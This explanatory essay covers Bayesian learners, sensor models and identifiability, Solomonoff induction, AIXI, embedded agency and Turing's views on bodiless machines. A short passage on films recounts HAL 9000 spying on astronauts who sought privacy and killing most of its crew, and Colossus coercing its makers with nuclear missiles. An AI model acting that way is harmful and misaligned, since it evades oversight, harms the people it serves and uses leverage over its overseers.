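# Whether an ideal learner must be taught to interpret its senses, and what a body adds to machine knowledge

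## What does a Bayesian learner start with, and where does its sensor come in?

Every learning system, natural or artificial, works from signals. A camera delivers a grid of brightness values, a microphone a stream of pressure measurements, and a text file a string of character codes. A machine receives all of these as lists of numbers, and nothing in a list of numbers marks it as a picture of a cat. Philosophers have long asked how a learner gets from such numbers to knowledge of the things that produced them. The question also matters in practice to people who build robots, train neural networks, or try to forecast what either will be able to do.

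Much of the disagreement is about what the learner needs in advance. On one view, a good enough reasoner could work out what its inputs are about from the inputs alone. On another, a designer, a teacher, evolution or something else has to supply that link, and the learner may also need a body. The two sides can easily argue about different questions, because a learner may predict its next input very well without having learned what causes it, and may be able to learn something in principle that would take more data or computing than anyone has. The simplest place to start is an idealised learner with unlimited computing power that reasons by the rules of probability.

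### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian learner, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each one a probability before it sees any data. That probability is the prior. Each hypothesis also implies how probable any particular data would be if the hypothesis were true, and this is the likelihood. When data arrive, the learner multiplies prior by likelihood for every hypothesis and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled figure is the posterior. For a hypothesis H and data x:

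P(H | x) = P(x | H) × P(H) / P(x)

Here P(x) is the sum of likelihood times prior over the whole list. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so there is little to dispute. A theory of learning also needs a rule called conditionalization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, rationality requires that when you become certain of some new evidence, you replace your old probability for each statement with your old probability for that statement given the evidence.

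Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, treat a complete hypothesis as a probability distribution over observations, with or without a mechanism behind it. For example, "the coin is fair" means that heads has probability 0.5 whatever came before. They also assume that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. Their focus is Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis. They write that the learner's initial beliefs, or prior, stop mattering over a long enough run, but that in practice the prior matters and one should choose it sensibly. In some cases the prior never stops mattering, and a sensor of unknown type can produce such a case.

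### The sensor model

The sensor model is part of the likelihood. A hypothesis about the weather does not by itself imply anything about an instrument's readings, so the learner needs a model of the world, which gives the probability of each state, and a sensor model, which gives the probability of each reading in each state. Multiplying the two and summing over the states gives the probability of the reading.

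Russell and Norvig (2002), in *Probabilistic Reasoning over Time*, a draft chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, describe a security guard who works underground and wants to know if it is raining. His only evidence is whether the director arrives with an umbrella. In his world model, the chance of rain is 70% after a rainy day and 30% after a dry one. In his sensor model, the director carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. If the guard starts from even odds, he puts the chance of rain at 82% after seeing one umbrella and 88% after seeing a second the next morning. The sensor model runs from the world to the reading, because rain causes the director to bring an umbrella, and the guard uses it to reason back from the umbrella to the weather.

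He could do this because Russell and Norvig gave him every number. They note that a learner can also estimate both models from observations. It infers what the hidden states probably were, uses those guesses to improve the models, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. A smaller example shows where this method gets stuck if the learner has no instruction about its sensor.

### A sensor that may be reversed

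Suppose a sensor sits outdoors and gives one reading a day, High or Low. If it is normal, it reads High on 90% of warm days and 10% of cold ones. If the factory wired it backwards, it reads High on 10% of warm days and 90% of cold ones. The learner gives each possibility a prior of one half, treats the days as independent, and has nothing to go on except the readings. (A belief like "the sensor is reversed", uncertain and open to revision, about how inputs correspond to things in the learner's model of the world, is a bridge hypothesis.)

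Now suppose the learner knows that 80% of days are warm. A normal sensor will then read High with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a reversed one with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Each High multiplies the odds on "normal" by 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, and each Low divides them by the same amount. After seven Highs and three Lows, there are four more Highs than Lows, so the odds that the sensor is normal are 2.85⁴, or about 66 to 1. That is a probability of 98.5%, reached without checking any reading against the actual temperature.

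If 50% of days are warm, both kinds of sensor read High half the time, so the odds between them stay even whether the learner takes ten readings or ten billion.

| Share of days known to be warm | Chance of High, normal sensor | Chance of High, reversed sensor | Odds on "normal" after seven Highs in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 6,561 to 1 |
| 80% | 74% | 26% | 66 to 1 |
| 60% | 58% | 42% | 3.6 to 1 |
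| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 20% | 26% | 74% | 1 to 66 |

The learner uses what it knows about the world to make up for what it doesn't know about the sensor, and this works better the more the probabilities of warm and cold differ. When they are equal, swapping "warm" with "cold" and "normal" with "reversed" leaves the probability of every possible record of readings unchanged. The same is true when weather comes in runs, as long as warm and cold spells are equally persistent. More readings of the same kind therefore can't reveal whether the sensor is reversed, and the learner needs something else to break the symmetry.

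The learner might not know that 80% of days are warm. Suppose it gives 90% probability to a climate in which 80% of days are warm and 10% to one in which 20% are, and still considers a normal and a reversed sensor equally likely. In the long run, 74% of readings are High. A normal sensor in the warm climate and a reversed sensor in the cold climate would both produce exactly that figure. The readings rule out the other two combinations but leave these two at their original odds of 9 to 1. However long it runs, the learner will therefore remain 90% sure that its sensor is normal, because those odds come from its initial beliefs about the climate and not from the readings.

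Statisticians call a feature of the world identifiable if enough data of a given kind would settle it. The strict definition, which Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) give in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, requires any two different settings of a model's unknowns to produce different probabilities for the observations. They point out that models with hidden categories generally fail this test, because relabeling the categories does not change the distribution of the observations. They regard this label swapping as a minor nuisance in most practical work, and *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) takes the same view. That is reasonable for a statistician, who can look at a few members of each category and name the category. But label swapping is the whole problem for a learner that has no access to the world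 except its readings, because it cannot look at the members.

The same problem arises with any instrument of unknown quality. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) studied language models (neural networks trained to predict text) as judges of whether an answer to a question agrees with a reference answer. Here the judge is the sensor, and whether each answer is right corresponds to the weather. One verdict per answer is never enough to separate the judge's error rates from the share of answers that are right. Three or more independent verdicts on each answer make the error rates identifiable, except that a good judge of mostly right answers and a perverse judge of mostly wrong ones, which accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, yield the same verdicts. Zhang and Martinez choose between these two explanations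 by assuming that the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. This assumption is weak enough that the smallest model they tested met it, even though it accepted 79% of wrong answers and about 88% of right ones. If a judge really were perverse, though, their method without labels would rate it as good and mistake right answers for wrong ones and wrong answers for right ones.

Medical statisticians make much the same assumption. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) calls it "reasonable", and for a working diagnostic test it surely is. When more is at stake, they collect better data. In *Partially-Latent Class Models (pLCM) for Case-Control Studies of Childhood Pneumonia Etiology* (2014), the unknowns are how often each germ causes the disease and how often the ordinary test for that germ detects it. Determining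 both takes gold-standard measurements. Investigators who have only the ordinary tests must bring in scientific knowledge about one of the two, usually the detection rate.

### When the sensor model is fixed and wrong

So far the learner has allowed for a reversed sensor. Now it is certain that the sensor is normal, but has an open mind about the climate. In fact, the sensor is reversed and 80% of days are warm. The learner sees High on 26% of days and concludes that 20% of days are warm. That conclusion fits the readings exactly, so they will never give the learner a reason to doubt it. On the roughly three days in four that read Low, the learner is 97% sure that it is cold, but 97% of those days are warm.

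Bayes' rule cannot raise a prior of zero, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. It can raise a tiny prior. If the learner starts by giving "reversed" one chance in a million, and knows the climate, it needs 14 more Lows than Highs to make the odds even, which takes about a month of daily readings. Statisticians call the resulting advice Cromwell's rule, which is never to give probability 0 or 1 to anything that logic does not settle.

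Sometimes the data clearly conflict with every hypothesis the learner allows, and it still cannot reach the right one. Suppose it is certain both that the sensor is normal and that at least 60% of days are warm. Every hypothesis on its list then predicts at least 58% Highs, but it is seeing 26%. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, showed that under fairly general conditions the posterior in such cases concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts data from another. In this example the closest hypothesis is 60% warm days, so the learner becomes steadily more certain of a wrong answer. Its stated margins of error can't be trusted either. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian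 inference* (2020) notes that under a wrong model the true reliability of a Bayesian interval can be arbitrarily far from the stated figure.

The usual sensor model for repeated verdicts from language-model judges treats the verdicts as independent, but Zhang and Martinez found that they are far from independent. On one half of their benchmark, ten verdicts from the same model on the same answer carried only as much information as one or two independent ones. The 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate, calculated by assuming independence, excluded the value computed from human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set.

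Engineers have built the reversed sensor by accident more than once. A Russian Proton-M rocket crashed at the Baikonur launch site on July 2, 2013. Interfax's *Incorrect installation of angular rate sensors behind July 2 Proton-M crash* (2013) reports the official finding that workers had wrongly installed three sensors that measure how fast the rocket turns, and that the ground tests then in use could not have revealed the error. According to SpaceNews, marks on the wreckage were consistent with someone having forced the sensors in at 180 degrees to their proper position. The control system interpreted the readings in a fixed way, and according to AmericaSpace, its attempts to "correct" the rocket's position swung the rocket wildly until it crashed. NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* describes a similar error in a capsule that was carrying samples of the solar wind back to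 Earth in 2004. The design had the deceleration switches upside down, so they never detected the atmosphere and the parachute never opened. The board listed several causes, including a failure to treat the switches as sensors in testing.

### What "being taught" can mean

People who say that a learner must be taught to read its senses may mean different things. The most literal meaning is that somebody gives the learner the map from readings to the world, for example by telling it that High means warm nine times in ten. Russell and Norvig did this for the guard, and an engineer does it when she writes a calibration curve into a program.

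Somebody can also supply labelled examples, which are readings paired with the true state of the world, and let the learner infer the map from them. In the fifty-fifty climate, where unlabelled readings don't help, one High on a day that the learner knows to be warm makes the odds 9 to 1 that the sensor is normal. A second makes them 81 to 1, which is stronger evidence than the ten unlabelled readings gave in the warm climate. Zhang and Martinez prove a corresponding result for their judges. Once the true answer is available for a random subset of items, their method no longer needs the assumption that the judge is better than chance.

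Alternatively, nobody supplies anything about this particular sensor, and the learner must rely on its inductive bias, meaning whatever in its design makes it favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Examples include a prior that leans towards warm climates and a built-in presumption that instruments are right more often than wrong.

In practice the kinds of teaching mix. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on Hasok Chang's book of that name, compares thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three agree at 0 and 100 degrees because their makers marked them at those points. Between those points they disagree. When mercury reads 50, alcohol reads 44 and water reads 26. The two labelled points did not determine the whole map from the liquid's height to temperature, so a further assumption was needed, such as that the liquid expands evenly.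 Testing that assumption would already require a way to measure temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

Any Bayesian learner starts with a prior, and therefore a bias, so in the broadest sense none is wholly untaught. The disagreement that matters is over how much of the mapping between the world and the learner's sensor readings that bias must already contain.

### Sensing, acting and having a body

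The learner in the example only receives readings and does not affect the weather. A system that acts also has outputs that change the state of the world, so it needs to know what they do. Robotics models sensing and acting separately. Course slides from the University of Washington list a sensor model, which gives the probability of a reading given the state, and an action model, which gives the probability of the new state given the old state and the action. An intervention is an action that sets a variable instead of just observing its value. If the learner switches on a heater under the outdoor sensor, the next reading is as good as a labelled example. That works only if the learner knows that the device heats, because the symmetry returns if it might equally be a cooler.

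An embodied system has a physical or simulated body with sensors and effectors (motors, limbs, grippers), through which it acts on its surroundings. A weather station only senses. A program that trades shares both senses and acts, but it acts by sending messages and needs no body in the ordinary sense. A walking robot also does both, from a particular place and with a particular shape and weight.

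Grounding is a connection between a system's internal symbols or states and the things they are about. A learner in the fifty-fifty climate can record every High and Low without error and still have no reason to attach the word "warm" to one rather than the other.

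## What do popular and technical pictures of a machine mind without a body claim?

Soon after engineers built the first electronic computers, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out much of the theory behind them, asked whether a thinking machine would need a body. He gave two different answers in two years.

### Turing's two routes

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing imagined replacing a man part by part with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, mechanical hands and an electronic brain. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which could endanger the public, and it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to make a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical to try. He proposed instead to see what a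 brain could do with almost no body, and suggested five fields for it: chess and other games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Games and cryptography suited such a machine because they need little contact with the outside world. Turing thought language learning would be the most impressive of the five, but that it depended too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible.

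Turing still allowed this "brain" organs of sight, speech and hearing, at most. He noted that a chess machine would need eyes good enough to tell one position from another on a special board.

By 1950, when he published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing was more hopeful about language. The paper describes his test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing liked the typed format because it separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. He suggested that engineers build a simple "child machine" and educate it instead of programming an adult mind directly. The machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, but he wrote that "We need not be too concerned" about that, because Helen Keller's education had shown that two-way communication between teacher and pupil is enough.

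Keller is a weaker example than he suggested. She was deaf and blind from infancy, but she had a sense of touch and could move freely around a house and garden, and her teacher spelled words into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Her case shows that a person can learn without sight and hearing, but not what a pupil could learn with no body at all.

At the end of the paper, Turing weighed two ways to start. One was to begin with an abstract activity like chess. The other was to give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and recommended trying both. In either case a person does much of the work, by choosing a tidy domain or by pointing and naming, so Turing never claimed that a machine could work out unaided what its inputs meant.

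### Computers on the screen

Bodiless machines are familiar from films, but they rarely lack senses or a means of acting. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), appears on screen as a red lens and a calm voice, but it has cameras and microphones all over the ship. When two astronauts shut themselves in a pod to talk in private, it reads their lips through the window. It also controls the doors, the life support and the pods, and uses them to kill most of the crew.

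In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government seals a computer inside a mountain and gives it control of the country's nuclear missiles. At first Colossus communicates only in text. It finds a Soviet counterpart, and the two build a common language that starts from simple arithmetic and soon becomes too advanced for the human mathematicians to follow. Colossus then forces its makers to install cameras and microphones around its designer and to build it a voice. It has no hands, so it acts through people, who obey its orders because they fear the missiles.

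Samantha, the operating system in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), is the closest of the three to a pure mind, but she still hears her owner through an earpiece, reads his files and sees through the camera of a phone propped in his shirt pocket. She acts by sending messages, and at one point recruits a woman to stand in for the body she lacks.

None of these films shows a machine learning to see. HAL already connects the shapes of lips with words, and Colossus can use its new cameras as soon as the technicians plug them in. The machines already have what the previous section called a sensor model when their stories start. The closest the films come to showing a machine's education is when HAL, as an astronaut shuts it down, recalls an instructor who taught it a song.

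### AIXI, the ideal agent

The technical counterpart of these machines is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised by adding actions and rewards to Solomonoff induction. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes the agent and its environment as interacting in a loop. In each cycle the agent takes an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare, for instance +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 the rest of the time.

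AIXI chooses its action in cycle k by this rule, where m is the last cycle of its life:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that could be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum runs over every program that, given the agent's actions, would output the observations and rewards in question. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, and programs that conflict with what the agent has already seen get no weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do and pick the best action at each step until the end of the agent's life.

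Suppose, for example, that only two programs still fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 13, so the shorter one has eight times the weight. Both predict that pressing the left button gives a reward of 1. For the right button, the shorter program predicts a reward of 0 and the longer one predicts 5. With one cycle left, AIXI presses left, because the expected reward is 1 for left and 5/9 for right. With ten cycles left, it presses right once and then keeps pressing whichever button gives the higher reward. The expected total for this plan is about 13.6, compared with 10 for always pressing left. AIXI therefore experiments when it has time to use the result, without needing a separate instruction to do so.

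No computer could run the full rule. Researchers have built a rough approximation, which according to Hutter learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. AIXI is also ideal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, explains that no agent earns more reward on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Another agent may do better in a particular environment.

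AIXI starts with almost no information about what its inputs mean, except that its rule specifies which part is the reward. Turing had already pointed out that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, and AIXI's observations are one such channel.

Hutter also imagines AIXI in a humanoid robot, with a camera and microphone for observations, motors and a loudspeaker for actions, and a reward that depends partly on its battery level and the condition of its body. The robot would have to learn vision, language and movement from scratch. He adds that it would need a teacher at first, or it "would simply run out of battery". His reason is that the robot might not survive long enough to learn on its own.

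AIXI stands outside its environment even when it has a robot's body. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate. AIXI's observations affect which actions it chooses, but nothing that happens in the environment can change how it chooses them. They compare it to a person playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, extend the comparison with two characters. Alexei plays a game through a screen and a controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it, and she is made of the same parts as everything else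 in it.

The separation is built into the mathematics. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. The robot could learn that a low battery goes with low reward, but it could not consider the hypothesis that the machine choosing its actions is one of the objects in the room. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that if a second AIXI is in the same room, the true environment is missing from the first agent's list of hypotheses, so proofs that assume it is there no longer apply. Theorists have proposed versions of AIXI that can reason about agents like themselves, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that a leading one still assumes unlimited computing power.

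### A message from the stars

AIXI's rule does not specify how much a very good reasoner could learn from a small amount of data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, tried to give readers a sense of this in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*.

In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140, and Einsteins are a thousand times more common than in our world. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, timed so that one change reaches Earth each second. People treat the sequence as bits. They soon notice that each group of 32 bits resembles the next, and that each group divides naturally into four sets of eight. After about five hours, at the 16,385th bit, the message begins to roughly repeat. Since 16,384 is 32 times 512, this suggests a picture with 512 cells in each row. The stars stop after 256 rows. The whole message is 4,194,304 bits,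 or half a megabyte, and takes about a month and a half to arrive.

Neighbouring cells in the picture resemble each other more along one axis than along the other, which wouldn't happen in an ordinary flat image on a symmetrical grid. After years of work, two theories survive. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the other, the grid encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern in which simple rules turn each state of a grid into the next. To guard against theories that fit only the data they came from, teachers show gifted students the first 32 rows and test how well their models predict the other 224.

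Ten years later a second grid arrives. The first 128 bits, which take about two minutes to arrive, are enough to show that the grid fits small movements of objects in the 3+2 dimensional space and looks nothing like the next state of any leading automaton. Physicists can now find elegant equations of motion, but not enough of them to describe a complete universe. After another ten years, a third grid reveals acceleration, because two pictures of an object show how far it moved and a third shows whether that movement is changing. Physicists have to make major revisions to their theory. The fourth grid adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

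Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of sensory data. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the time it saw the third frame of a falling apple, and might do so from the first frame if it showed a bent blade of grass. In both cases he means that it would have the theory "as a hypothesis", and he allows that it might still think Newton's theory more likely. This is a much weaker claim than that three frames could prove general relativity, but it is bold enough that people have since tested it against what a webcam records.

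Yudkowsky argues that the right theory is not very complicated, and that a powerful enough reasoner would find it among the simple ones. Riemann, for example, worked out the geometry that general relativity needs before Einstein had a use for it. Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what a reasoner can learn. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. (In a fifty-fifty climate, for example, the outdoor sensor's readings are uncorrelated with whether the factory wired it backwards.) But he thinks people wrongly assume that the limit must be close to what humans achieve.

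The story illustrates that limit well, but it is weaker as evidence that such inferences succeed, because Yudkowsky decided that the 3+2 dimensional theory was right. His physicists also start with centuries of mathematics and a physics that their ancestors built by handling things. He anticipates part of this objection and replies that minds that had never seen a three-dimensional scene projected onto a flat grid would still have invented projections.

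### Three claims that get run together

These pictures can give the impression of a mind in a box that can figure out anything. That impression combines three claims, and a person can accept any one without the others.

The most modest claim is that a mind can exist without a body. Turing's child machine and Samantha both illustrate it. Genewein and colleagues give it some support by pointing out that an AI system is a program, which any sufficiently powerful computer can run. Nobody in this section describes a mind with no inputs or outputs, so the claim is that a mind's connections to the world need not be eyes and limbs. The claim also doesn't specify how the mind learned what it knows. People could have taught it everything, which is roughly what Turing had in mind. The AI researcher François Chollet, who mocks the idea of intelligence as a "brain in a jar", objects to more than this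 modest claim.

A stronger claim is that a raw stream of data is enough to learn what lies behind it. Yudkowsky's story depends on this claim, while the films don't address it. Turing never made it, and he gave an example that counts against it in practice. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could test every program of that size, but even if each unit held only one bit, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, a 302-digit number. Even a simple process can therefore be impossible for any real investigator to work out from its output alone.

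The boldest claim is that thought can replace experiment entirely. AIXI, a theoretical ideal reasoner, is a counterexample. In the two-button example, it has drawn every conclusion its history allows, but it still has to press the right-hand button to find out what reward that button gives. Yudkowsky's physicists cannot touch the objects they study, but they also depend on new data. Years of thought left them with two theories, and they eliminated one after seeing two minutes of the second grid. Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed, and a good simulation can replace some of them. But Genewein and colleagues note that when a process is too complex to simulate precisely, as with weather, living things and economies, even a superintelligence would have to wait for the experiment to run in real time.

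## Does an ideal learner have to be told how its sensors encode the world?

There is a strong mathematical case that an ideal learner doesn't need to be told how its sensors encode the world, if all that matters is prediction. A learner with no information about its sensor can give some probability to every way the sensor might work and update on the readings. It will predict worse than a learner whose designer described the sensor to it, but the difference has a limit, which is low for ordinary sensors.

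The case rests on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964.

### The universal mixture

The learner sees a string of symbols, x, and has to predict what comes next. Each hypothesis, written ν, is a program that assigns a probability ν(x) to every possible string. Its description length K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest such program on some fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives each hypothesis a prior of 2^(−K(ν)), which halves with every extra bit, as in AIXI's rule. The learner's own probability for x is the weighted sum over all hypotheses:

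M(x) = Σ(ν) 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

Rathmanner and Hutter give another way to picture M. If the universal machine runs a program made of coin flips, M(x) is, up to a constant factor, the probability that its output begins with x. They see M as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits and Ockham's preference for the simplest.

The key property of M takes one line to prove. Pick any hypothesis ν and separate its term from the rest of the sum:

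M(x) = 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x) + (all other terms) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

None of the other terms is negative, so dropping them can only make the total smaller. Mathematicians call this property dominance.

To see what it means for prediction, score a predictor by its surprise. If it gave probability 1/2 to the symbol that came next, it loses 1 bit. If it gave 1/4, it loses 2 bits, and if it was certain and right, it loses nothing. In general the loss is −log₂ of the probability. Because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply, their losses add, and the total loss on x is −log₂ M(x). Taking logarithms of the inequality gives:

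−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + K(ν)

So the learner's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that used ν from the start by at most K(ν) bits, however long x is. If ν is a 1,000-bit program, the extra loss over a million symbols averages at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol. If ν also predicts every symbol with certainty, its own loss is zero, so the learner's total loss is at most 1,000 bits. The learner can then make at most 1,000 mistakes, because it loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less.

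Hutter shows that any other prior that a short program can compute improves on this limit by at most a constant, and that for most hypotheses ν, a number of errors proportional to K(ν) is unavoidable.

### What an unknown encoding costs

Let f be the encoding, a computable procedure that turns events in the world into the numbers the learner receives. For a camera, f includes the order of the pixels and the scale of brightness. Hutter's paper is about prediction in general, but applying it to sensors takes only one more step.

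Suppose two learners have the same camera, but only one has been told f. The informed learner uses the universal mixture M to predict the world, then runs each prediction through f to predict the readings. This method assigns probabilities to readings, and its program needs only f and a fixed amount of code. It is therefore one of the uninformed learner's hypotheses, with a description length of about K(f). (Hutter's list of hypotheses includes it because the list is slightly wider than the computable ones and contains M itself.) By the inequality above, not knowing f adds at most about K(f) bits to the learner's total loss.

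The reversed outdoor sensor is a simple example of this. With a prior of one half on each kind of wiring, not knowing the wiring adds at most 1 bit to the learner's total prediction loss, however many readings it takes. In the climate where 80% of days are warm, it adds part of that bit while the learner works out which sensor it has. In the fifty-fifty climate, it adds nothing, even though the learner can never tell from the readings which sensor it has. A limit on prediction loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner knows what its readings are about.

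The limit also doesn't determine when the learner makes its errors. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a picture with a description length of a million bits that repeats forever. At the start, the learner may still make up to about a million errors. After seeing the whole picture once, it has very few left to make, because the rest is copying. Most encodings resemble the picture, in that the learner makes its extra errors early and benefits from then on. But a sensor that reverses itself in its third year causes no extra errors until then, and the learner can't prepare for it.

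### Scrambled pixels

A simple example shows how a learner can discover an encoding. Suppose a camera has three pixels in a row, A, B and C, each black or white. The learner doesn't know their order, but it knows that neighbouring pixels match 90% of the time. Reversing the row changes none of its predictions, so it can learn only which pixel is in the middle.

Suppose that in one frame A and B match and C differs. This frame has probability 0.045 if A or B is in the middle and 0.005 if C is. In another frame, B and C match and A differs, so A is unlikely to be in the middle. If the frames are independent, the learner can be 82% sure after seeing both that B is in the middle, without being given any labels. Its total loss from not knowing the order cannot exceed log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

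A camera with 16 by 16 pixels and 8 bits of brightness per pixel produces raw frames of 2,048 bits. The 256 pixels can be ordered in 256! ways. If the learner gives each order the same prior, its loss from not knowing the right one is at most log₂(256!), or about 1,684 bits, which is less than one raw frame. This loss is less than a thousandth of one percent of the data in an hour of raw video at 30 frames a second.

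Using this prior directly, however, would take an infeasible amount of computation. The learner would have to calculate the probability of the video under each of the 256! (about 8.6 × 10⁵⁰⁶) orders and add up the results. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had been a computer checking a billion billion orders a second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked about 4 × 10¹¹⁵.

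An exact calculation is sometimes possible even with a huge number of hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter describe context tree weighting, an algorithm that predicts the next bit from the last few by averaging over every rule of a certain tree-like form. If the rules look back at most twelve bits, there are about 10⁷²⁴ of them, more than there are pixel orders, but the algorithm computes the exact average efficiently because the rules share most of their parts. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for summing over pixel orders under a realistic model of images. Practical methods avoid the sum and look for pixels that vary together.

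### Encrypted video

Some encodings leave no such clues. Suppose the camera encrypts its video with AES, a standard cipher, under a 256-bit key that the learner doesn't have. A program for AES fits in a few kilobytes and the key adds 256 bits, so K(f) is smaller than the number of bits in one second of raw video.

The ideal learner can read this stream by considering all 2²⁵⁶ keys, nearly all of which turn the video into noise. If real frames compress to half their size, only about one in 2¹⁰²⁴ possible frames looks real. The chance that any of the wrong keys produces such a frame is negligible, so in principle a single frame identifies the right key.

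A real computer has no known practical way to make sense of the same encrypted video without the key. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and cipher designers try to ensure that no attack is much faster than trying them all. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, but cryptographers have attacked AES for more than 25 years without finding a practical one. Without such a method, a learner can't distinguish the video from coin flips, and more footage won't help. If it were told the 32-byte key, it could predict the video as well as anyone.

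Even an ideal learner cannot learn to interpret video encrypted with a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message. K(f) then grows by one bit with every bit of video, so the upper limit on the learner's loss rises as fast as the data arrive.

### What the learner still starts with

A critic can object that the designer has given these learners a lot. The one with the scrambled camera started with a model of what images look like and the information that the pixels had a fixed order. Solomonoff's learner starts with a list of every computable hypothesis, a machine on which to measure their lengths, and Bayes' rule.

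Defenders accept this, since every Bayesian needs a prior, but they reply that a universal prior contains nothing specific to cameras or any other sensor. Hutter proves that describing the hypotheses differently changes the universal prior by at most a constant factor, if a short program translates between the two descriptions.

Treating all possibilities as equally likely lacks this property, though it sounds just as neutral. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine drawing 1,000 balls from an urn of black and white ones. If every number of black balls is equally likely, the chance of exactly 500 is about 0.1%. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, it is about 2.5%. Treating every pixel order as equally likely is a similar choice. It gives the usual row-by-row order a probability of 1/256!, whereas a universal prior gives it a far higher probability because a very short program describes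 it. A learner with an ordinary camera would therefore lose much less than 1,684 bits.

The world might also not be computable, in which case the true hypothesis isn't on the list. Even then, according to Rathmanner and Hutter, the universal mixture's expected loss exceeds any computable predictor's by at most about the length of that predictor's program. So if an engineer could write a program that predicts the camera well, the untaught learner would eventually do nearly as well.

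I think that answers the objection as far as sensors are concerned.

 The prior has to be broad, but nobody has to know anything about the camera to write it down.

### The choice of machine

A string's description length depends on which universal machine runs the programs. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that any string, however complex, could have a description length of 1 on some machine. Switching machines changes every description length by at most a constant. This constant is the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, and it can be large.

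Suppose a rigged machine makes "the sensor is reversed" 1,000 bits shorter than "the sensor is normal". In the climate where 80% of days are warm, a normal sensor reads High 74% of the time and a reversed one 26%. If the sensor is normal, each daily reading favours "normal" by about 0.72 bits on average, so the learner would need about 1,380 readings, or nearly four years, to overcome that head start. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if a machine has no programs shorter than m bits, the limit on errors guarantees nothing about the first m predictions. Hutter suggests that a constant of 100 is reasonable, and maybe even 2³⁰. The small camera would take almost five hours to produce 2³⁰ bits of raw video.

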